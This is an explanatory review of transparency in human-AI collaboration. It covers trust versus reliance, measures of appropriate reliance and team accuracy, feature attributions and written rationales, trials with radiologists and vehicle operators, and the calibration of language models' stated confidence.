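# Transparency in human-AI collaboration: what systems can disclose and whether it helps

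## What an AI system can disclose, and how its effect is measured

Transparency in human-AI collaboration means making information about an AI system's outputs, reliability, limits or actions available to the people who work with it. A hospital's software may show a doctor which test results raised a patient's risk score, and the seller of a coding assistant may publish a list of tasks it does badly. The subject grew out of research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, where crews sometimes followed faulty machines or ignored working ones. AI systems made this problem harder because even their developers often cannot trace what produced a particular output.

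People usually hope that disclosure will make users better judges of a system. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the hope that an explanation will help the responsible person know when to trust a suggestion and when to doubt it. Testing this takes some care because a disclosure may make people like a system more without changing what they do, or may change what they do without making them right more often.

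### Advising and acting

In the simplest arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. For example, a used-car shopper pastes in a listing, the system marks the asking price as reasonable or overpriced, and the shopper decides whether to buy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a laboratory task of this kind, built from German car listings. Bansal and colleagues mention more serious cases, in which a system predicts which patients will probably return to hospital or which defendants will reoffend, and the doctor or judge makes the final decision and is accountable for it. Each case involves one decision and one piece of advice, and someone can usually establish the correct answer afterwards.

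In the other arrangement, a person hands the work itself to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent asked to arrange a family holiday may search for flights, compare hotels, fill in the booking forms and pay a deposit before it reports back. The person supervises. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a paper on developers who use coding agents, divides this supervision into defining goals, evaluating outcomes and intervening when necessary.

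The less closely a person supervises an AI agent, the more their knowledge of its work depends on what the system discloses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the user's role. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent for a consequential step. An observer has only an activity log and an emergency off switch.

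*From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes finance cases in which the AI system made the decision and the employee had to explain it to the customer. These employees need reasons they can give customers, which may differ from the reasons that would help someone make the decision.

### What the user can be told

Disclosures fall into five broad types, each of which answers a different question.

| Disclosure | The user's question | Example |
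|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Why did the system produce this output? | "Overpriced: the mileage is high for a car of this age" |
| Confidence | How likely is this output to be right? | "82% likely to be overpriced" |
| Known limits | What does the system do badly, and what is it unfit for? | "Not tested on cars more than twenty years old" |
| Records of actions | What did the system do, and in what order? | "Compared six hotels, chose one, paid a deposit" |
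| Sources | Where did this information come from? | A link to the hotel's cancellation terms |

Designers arrived at lists like this partly by collecting the questions people ask. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) matches the questions in one such collection, the XAI Question Bank, to technical ways of answering them. The bank includes questions about how accurate or reliable the predictions are, the system's limitations and where its data came from. *Information That Matters* (2024) presented a shortened version to people affected by algorithmic decisions. For large language models, the systems behind most current chatbots, *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) lists four common approaches: reporting on the model, publishing evaluation results, providing explanations and communicating uncertainty.

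Those four do not include records of actions, which matter much more once a system acts over many steps. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a user of an AI agent needs to know what the agent is doing now, which tools it used and with what inputs, where to intervene, and whether a step can be undone. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading an agent's maturity, has separate entries for documenting limits, tying answers to their sources, letting someone inspect a run's model and tool calls afterwards, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI agent.

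These types of disclosure overlap in practice and are easy to confuse. A complete record of an agent's actions can still leave the user guessing why it preferred one hotel, and a convincing reason can omit the step that went wrong. A confidence figure applies to a single output, whereas a statement of known limits covers a class of cases, including some where the confidence figure may be worthless. Even a good confidence figure can mislead when it is unclear what the figure refers to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may be uncertain about the state of the world, the consequences of an action or its own reasoning. A traveller who reads "90% confident" beside a booking cannot tell whether the figure refers to the price, the payment or the plan.

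### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, and research on whether disclosure helps rests on that distinction. The paper defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An agent here is any machine or person acting on someone's behalf. Reliance is a behaviour, namely what the person does with the machine. The paper places the two at different points in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on.

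Trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See's review opens with examples of what researchers call misuse, where people rely on a machine beyond what it can do, and disuse, where they reject what it can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

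In a later formal treatment, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) go further and call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system. A car buyer with ten minutes left before the dealer closes may follow a price checker she distrusts. Another buyer may trust the same checker but overrule it because he knows this model of car well.

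Researchers have to measure trust and reliance separately. Trust is an attitude that people have to report, so it is measured with questionnaires. Researchers measure reliance by observing behaviour, for instance by recording whether a person accepts the AI's advice or, where the answer is a number, how far the person moves an initial estimate towards the AI's. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that questionnaires are a poor measure of reliance and observation a poor measure of trust, and that studies of explanations risk confusing trust with reliance. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that the two kinds of measure can disagree within a single study, but that researchers still mostly use self-report. If a new explanation raises the average trust rating from 3.5 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, the ratings don't show whether users follow more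 advice, or whether the extra advice they follow is right.

### Appropriate reliance

Most researchers aim for appropriate reliance, in which people follow the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. Counting how often people accept the AI's suggestions doesn't measure either one, because someone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the wrong ones.

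*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that capture the behaviour better. Agreement with correct advice is the proportion of cases with a correct AI answer in which the person chooses that answer. Error recovery is the proportion of cases with a wrong AI answer in which the person chooses the correct one. Rejecting the wrong answer is enough when there are only two options, but with five, a person can recognise the AI's mistake and still pick another wrong answer, which does not count as recovery.

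Both shares describe the final decision but don't show whether the AI influenced it. A shopper who already thought the car overpriced, and then sees the AI agree, would have reached the same verdict alone. To separate influence from coincidence, researchers need to record each person's first answer before showing the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) lays out the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. Researchers can then measure how often people abandon a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice.

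Schoeffer and colleagues note that people who give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice may anchor on it, and that many real decisions have no such step because the advice arrives with the case. Researchers have not settled on one measure, so two studies that report "appropriate reliance" can be measuring different quantities. Among 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten measured reliance from the final decision alone, ten compared the final decision with the person's first answer, and two used ratios of harmful to beneficial influence.

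### How team accuracy is calculated

Agreement and recovery combine into the figure that studies report most readily, the accuracy of the person and the AI together. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the agreement with correct advice and r the error recovery. Then

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The first term counts the cases where the AI is right and the person accepts its advice, and the second counts the cases where the AI is wrong and the person corrects it. Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overriding. The formula assumes that a person who rejects correct advice gets the answer wrong. This always holds when a question has exactly one right answer, as in the price check, but it can fail when several answers are acceptable.

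Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and a person accepts 90% of its correct advice and recovers 20% of its errors. The team scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, or 76%. The AI alone would have scored 80%. To beat it, the person's recoveries must outnumber the correct answers they throw away, which requires

r > p·(1 − a) / (1 − p)

With these figures the threshold is 0.4, so the person would have to catch and correct more than two errors in five. Bansal and colleagues call it complementary performance when a team does better than either the person or the AI alone.

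Now add an explanation to each piece of advice, and suppose it makes people more willing to go along. Agreement rises to 95% and recovery falls to 10%. Over a thousand decisions the change looks like this:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 720 | 760 |
| Correct advice rejected | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong advice corrected | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong advice left uncorrected | 160 | 180 |
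| Team accuracy | 76% | 78% |

With the explanation, accuracy rises by two points, but the person catches half as many of the AI's errors. A study that reported only accuracy would count the explanation as a success.

The person has not become a better judge of advice either. In a task with two options, people follow wrong advice at a rate of 1 − r, and someone who cannot tell good advice from bad follows both at the same rate. Before the explanation, this person followed 90% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice, a gap of ten points. Afterwards, they followed 95% and 90%, a gap of five. If they stopped checking and accepted all the advice, the team would score 80%, its best score so far, but there would be no human oversight.

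Team accuracy hides this because it gives much more weight to agreeing with the AI when it is right than to recovering when it is wrong. When the AI is right 80% of the time, one extra point of agreement offsets four lost points of recovery. The ratio is three to one in Mishra and colleagues' car task, where the AI was right 75% of the time, and nineteen to one for an AI that is right 95% of the time. The more accurate the AI, the less team accuracy depends on whether people catch its mistakes.

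The explanation in the example saved 40 correct answers from rejection but let 20 more errors through. If an uncorrected AI error does more than twice as much harm as a needless rejection, the explanation leaves users worse off, even though they get more answers right overall. If the AI meets harder cases than its designers planned for and its accuracy drops below two thirds, the team does better without the explanation, assuming a and r stay the same.

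Schoeffer and colleagues construct a starker example, which shows that accuracy can rise by the same amount whether people catch all of an AI's errors or none of them. The AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow half of its advice at random, so the team is right 50% of the time. Two interventions each raise team accuracy to 60%. Under the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, and override every error the AI makes. Under the second, they follow 90% of the advice and override none of the errors.

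The meaning of "appropriate" reliance is also disputed, and the worked example shows why. Without the explanation, the team scored below the AI alone, so the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet 160 of the team's 240 wrong answers came from wrong advice that the person failed to correct, which looks like relying on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace such contradictions to the usual definition, which judges each acceptance by how the case turned out. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own, and compare it with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would do with the same information. Any shortfall from that benchmark can include reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination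 loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Publishing the AI's accuracy might reduce reliance loss, while reducing discrimination loss requires clearer evidence about each case or a stronger incentive to look at it.

The formula fits the supervision of AI agents less neatly. Here a can be the share of sound runs that a person approves, and r the share of faulty runs that the person corrects. But a run of forty steps may contain only one bad step, and the assumption that rejecting a sound run leads to failure is often wrong. A traveller who turns down a good itinerary may well book another that is just as good. The formula then needs another term, p·(1 − a)·s, where s is the chance that the replacement also works. It still separates agreement (a) from recovery (r). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists the prevention of "meaningless approvals" as an open question for agents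 that ask for consent. A supervisor gives such approvals when a is close to one and r is close to zero.

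## The case for giving reasons with each output

An explanation is information offered as the reason for one output. Different types of explanation tell a person different things. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, names feature attributions, counterfactuals and comparable examples as three common types. A newer type is the written rationale that a language model produces.

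### Feature attribution

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. For a loan model, the inputs might be income and debt. For a text, they may be single words, which the screen can highlight. For a scan, they may be patches of the image, whose scores appear as a heat map.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a widely used method called SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

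Suppose a loan model uses income and debt to give each applicant an approval score between 0 and 1. With neither input, the score is 0.30, the model's average across all applicants. For one applicant, the score is 0.50 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone, and 0.80 with both. How much each input adds depends on which one the model receives first, so the method averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders.

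| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A loan officer using the model sees "income +0.30, debt +0.20". The two figures add up to 0.50, exactly the distance from the average score to this applicant's score. For any number of inputs n, the contribution of input i is

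φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, so the formula gives the plain average in the table.

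Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only method that adds up contributions in this way and meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes to give that input more weight.

These figures still don't show whether the inputs interact. Income alone raises the score by 0.20 and debt alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. The method splits the extra 0.20, which comes only from the combination, equally between the two. A second model whose inputs do not interact would produce the same attribution if it gave 0.60 with income alone, 0.50 with debt alone and 0.80 with both.

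The loan officer also cannot tell from the attribution whether 0.80 is the right score, because the attribution for a model that has learned a false pattern looks just as tidy as one for a sound model. The figures describe the model's arithmetic, so "+0.30" does not mean that a higher income would make this person more likely to repay. A rejected applicant also cannot use it to work out how much more they would need to earn.

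In practice, Shapley values are usually estimated because the number of combinations to evaluate rises quickly, from four with two inputs to more than a million with twenty. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact values is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. SHAP's approximations can assume that the inputs are independent and that the model is linear. Income and debt are rarely independent, so the estimate may draw on combinations of the two that hardly any real applicant has.

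An older method, LIME, varies the inputs around a single case and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose its settings by rule of thumb, so the contributions it assigns to the inputs may not add up to the output.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "With €3,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose using such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. Giving one does not require seeing inside the model.

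The drawback of this simplicity is that a counterfactual covers only one way to get a different result. The same applicant might also have succeeded with a higher income or a smaller loan, and someone has to choose which of these to show. In practice, changing one circumstance often changes others. For example, an applicant who sells a car to clear a debt may lose the job that required the car. A counterfactual also shows where the model's threshold is without showing whether that threshold is appropriate.

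Example-based explanations show past cases that resemble the present one. A loan officer might see six earlier applicants with nearly the same income and debt, five of whom repaid. Such an explanation is easy to grasp, but its usefulness depends on what counts as similar. The six may match the applicant on income but differ in job security, which the model never recorded. Haag describes these explanations as examples whose outcomes resemble the model's prediction, and showing only such examples will tend to make any prediction look well supported.

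### Written rationales

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary prose if a user asks for them. In a 2026 trial with radiologists, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues used the instruction "Diagnose the patient and explain step-by-step" (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Asking for steps can also change the answer, because the model writes its conclusion after the steps and builds on them. If the model adds its reasons afterwards, they can only justify the answer it has already given.

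A written rationale can include things that a list of scores cannot, such as how two symptoms fit together or why a rival diagnosis is less likely. It can also include false statements. One case in the trial described a 59-year-old woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and further masses in her liver. The rationale gave six grounds for the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye. One was headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case notes contained no laboratory result, only a record that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis.

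A radiologist with the notes at hand can catch a slip like that. It is much harder to tell whether the six grounds influenced the model's diagnosis of melanoma, since the model can write a fluent rationale whether or not they did.

### What a reason is supposed to do

Lundberg and Lee open by claiming that being able to interpret a prediction "engenders appropriate user trust" and "provides insight into how a model may be improved". Spitzer and colleagues write that explanations can "help physicians understand and verify the rationale behind a suggested diagnosis". Both statements rest on the idea that, without reasons, a person can judge an output only by their own opinion and the system's reputation.

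When a system gives a reason for its output, the person may notice that the reason is a bad one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung. A doctor doesn't need to know anything about machine learning to distrust that diagnosis.

A reason also helps people use knowledge that the system lacks. A loan officer who reads that a model rejected an applicant because of low income may know that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. Without the explanation, she could not tell whether the model had already accounted for the new job.

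The person may also have to defend the decision to somebody else. A patient can ask why the doctor ordered a biopsy, and a rejected borrower may want to contest the refusal, which is one of the purposes Wachter and colleagues have in mind for explanations. This reason for giving explanations would hold even if they never made decisions more accurate. However, a plausible explanation for a wrong answer also helps people defend that answer.

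### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Many experiments have found that explanations do not reduce overreliance, and Haag's meta-analysis finds only small gains over AI advice without them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think the tasks in these experiments partly explain the results. Someone who receives advice can accept it with almost no effort, or can engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the advice. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging against the value of a right answer, and that an explanation leads people to engage only if it makes checking much easier than solving.

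Checking an AI's explanation is often no easier than doing the task without it. In one earlier experiment, people guessed the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients with a figure for each. Checking the list took about as much work as judging the meal.

The trade-off can be put as a simple inequality. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, B the value of a right answer and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

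q · B > c

If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking an answer is worth a fifth of a cent when a right answer earns one cent, and ten cents when it earns fifty. This ignores the work of finding the right answer after catching an error. An explanation makes checking easier, and higher stakes make checking more valuable.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the studies, was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path ran through a wall.

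In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 cells, it reduced overreliance, and in an exploratory analysis it also raised accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them was nearly as tedious as solving the maze. When the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent. The last study measured how much the AI's help was worth to people in money, and they valued it more when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to read.

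So people do use explanations to catch errors under some conditions, but the mazes made errors easy to spot because every wrong answer came with a line that visibly crossed a wall. When a loan model gets an applicant wrong, its attribution contains no such mark. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a university news article, Helena Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task itself, and suggests that "maybe we need to build some."

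### Whether the explanation lets people verify the answer

Fok argues that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Fok compares the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished map border by border. Similarly, when the AI highlights a path through the maze, a person can check it without having to search for it.

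Verification depends on the task as well as the format, as two examples in the paper show. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, an AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers "yes" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who sees only the highlights will accept the wrong answer. To catch the error, the reader has to read the whole review, which amounts to doing the task without help.

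The paper calls this second case "plausible but wrong". Wrong answers often come with plausible reasons, so people can't always catch them by looking for bad reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake must solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

When people can verify an AI's answers, even an inaccurate AI can help. In the paper's hypothetical example, two people sort images into a thousand categories. Alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise every correct answer. They accept those answers and sort the remaining images themselves, which raises the first person's accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second's to 55%.

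Fok sorts 29 comparisons from published experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In five of them it did, one using mazes and four using question answering, and in all five the team outperformed both the person and the AI alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so without explanations. This pattern makes a good case for the hypothesis, but it still needs a separate test, because Fok sorted the comparisons after the results were known and whether an explanation "allows verification" is a matter of judgement.

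The two accounts overlap a lot, since an explanation that makes an answer easy to verify also reduces the effort of checking it, but they differ over what extra effort can achieve. On the cost-benefit account, raising the stakes should lead people to check more and catch more errors. If the verification argument is right, this won't happen with many explanations, because an officer can't tell from "income +0.30, debt +0.20" whether the applicant will repay, however long they study it. Repayment depends partly on future events that neither the officer nor the model can predict. Fok accepts that feature attributions are useful for other purposes, such as debugging a model or auditing it across thousands of loans.

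### A trial with radiologists

Medical diagnosis falls somewhere between the maze and the loan. A radiologist cannot confirm a diagnosis at a glance, but she can check each step of the rationale against the scan and what she knows about the disease.

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience in medicine, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 23 to 30. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a medical journal's image challenge. They read a short description of each case, viewed one or two CT or MRI images, and typed a diagnosis instead of picking from a list. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis.

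| Format of the AI's output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list), 80% (anywhere on list) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was right or wrong. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 points. This result is encouraging for supporters of written rationales, and it comes from experienced professionals working on realistic cases.

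Its weak point, shown in the second column, is that asking GPT-4 for steps made the diagnoses more accurate, so the step-by-step group received better advice as well as longer explanations. The difference of five percentage points is one case in twenty. Since radiologists followed correct advice roughly nine times in ten, that one extra correct diagnosis could by itself account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

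Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The advantage remained after they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though they note that this excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. Adjusting for the radiologists' experience, expertise and computer skills barely changed the advantage over a single diagnosis, which was 7.0 points. But the confidence interval now ran from −0.9 to 14.9, which includes zero, so chance became a more plausible explanation.

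The researchers think that rationales helped because radiologists could better judge whether the AI was right. Radiologists who saw the list of five followed its first suggestion most of the time even when it was wrong, which fits this view. The comparison with the single diagnosis doesn't fit it, because when both diagnosis and explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with the rationale and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. These two groups differed most clearly when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty. Radiologists then accepted 94.0% of the diagnoses that came with a step-by-step rationale, against 81.2% of the single diagnoses.

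The rationale therefore seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct answers, including some with bad reasons, without helping them catch more mistakes. GPT-4 alone also scored higher than every group of radiologists, so no format produced a team that did better than the AI alone.

### Operators of automated vehicles

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have tested a similar idea, which they call automation transparency. The operator's display shows how a decision aid reached its recommendation, and sometimes the predicted outcome. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 such experiments, most of them on military tasks such as managing drones. Showing the reasoning tended to help people who had to respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, usually without adding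 to their mental workload. Results for people who only watched were unclear.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without professional expertise. One of the few with experts shows that display design can undo the benefit. Licensed nuclear operators who had separate screens showing what the automation was doing across the whole plant detected fewer problems than operators without those screens.

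In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the aid had calculated each score and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

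With this display, students accepted about 91% of the correct recommendations, up from 86%, and rejected 73% of the wrong ones, compared with 72% without it. They also decided about a second faster. By the formula for team accuracy, this raises the share of right choices from 82.5% to 86.5%. The aid alone would have scored 75%, and the students had averaged about 83% in practice missions without advice. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice widened from 58 to 64 percentage points, so by this measure they became better at judging the aid.

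Yet almost none of the gain came from catching errors, although the display made them visible. If the aid had left rain out of its analysis, its graph had no rain symbol. The students could have checked the advice by comparing the graphs with the map, but being able to check was evidently not enough. One explanation, from the cost-benefit account, is that the comparison took some work and they had 25 seconds per mission.

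*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this type of task and found the same pattern. Showing the reasoning led people to accept more correct advice and made them more inclined to agree with the aid in general, but did not lead them to reject more wrong advice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues) found that the extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Without a recommendation, people given the information appeared to study it more closely but did not decide better.

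A study of ship navigation offers some evidence for explaining an aid's reasoning once, in advance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told students beforehand which criteria a collision-avoidance aid used. The students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take the rules of navigation into account, so the instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

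In the 2025 study of vehicle operators, people could also choose whether to see the reasoning. They asked for it on about 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. In the second of the study's two experiments, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for it.

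## The case for stating reliability and known limits

Some researchers think that explanations don't give users the information they most need. A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis mainly needs to know whether to believe it, and a heat map of influential pixels rarely settles that. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) argues that each piece of advice should come with evidence of how reliable it is, such as calibrated confidence scores, relevant reference cases, and alerts when a case differs from those the system learned from. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) similarly argues that clinicians are encouraged to try a system when its reasons make sense to them, but that a hospital's decision to deploy it depends on evidence that it works for different patients under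 real conditions.

In the cost-benefit account from the previous section, explanations are meant to make an AI's answers easier to check. A statement of reliability instead tells people how likely the AI is to be wrong, so they can focus their checking on the most doubtful answers.

A statement of reliability and known limits can take four forms. The simplest is one figure for overall accuracy, such as "right 80% of the time". The second is a confidence figure for a single case. The third is a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", which expresses doubt in words. The fourth is a model card, a standard document stating a model's intended use, data, tested performance and known limits.

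### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives at 90% confidence are right.

Suppose a system gives 200 answers at 90% confidence and 150 of them are right. Its accuracy on these answers is 75%, which is 15 points below its stated confidence. A gap of this size can lead users to skip checks they should make. If a right answer is worth 50 cents and a check costs 10 cents, a user who relies on the stated 10% chance of error would value the check at only 5 cents and skip it. The true chance of error is 25%, so the check is worth 12.5 cents, which is more than it costs.

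Expected calibration error, or ECE, combines the gaps at different levels of confidence into one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average stated confidence in the bin, and acc_b is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose the same system also gives 300 answers at lower confidence.

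| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 points, usually written 0.08. The result depends on the choice of bins. If all 500 answers went into one bin, the average confidence would be 74% and the accuracy 70%. The error would then be only 4 points, because the underconfidence in the bottom bin would partly cancel the overconfidence in the top bin.

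Partly for this reason, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

A system's confidence figures can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a system is right 80% of the time and puts "80%" beside every answer, its calibration error is zero, but the figure doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this weakness. This system would score 0.16, while one that put 100% beside every right answer and 0% beside every wrong one would score 0.

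### How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Developers can read a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Companies that sell models often don't reveal the probabilities, so most of the recent comparisons use stated confidence.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked AI agents 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. The agents had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. Two of the six models had the following results when the folder held only the relevant documents.

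| Model | Confidence band | Answers | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2 | 65.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol put every answer in the top confidence band, so users could not use its figures to find the 17% that were wrong. Fable 5's highest figures were close to accurate, but its answers in the next band were right much less often than stated. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the top band's gap between stated and actual accuracy grew slightly for GPT-5.6-sol, to 17 points, and reached 4.6 points for Fable 5.

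These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because Sánchez's audit found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers for how they were written, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". With irrelevant documents in the folder, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. Provisional rescoring lowered this to about half, which would still be a lot of confident mistakes.

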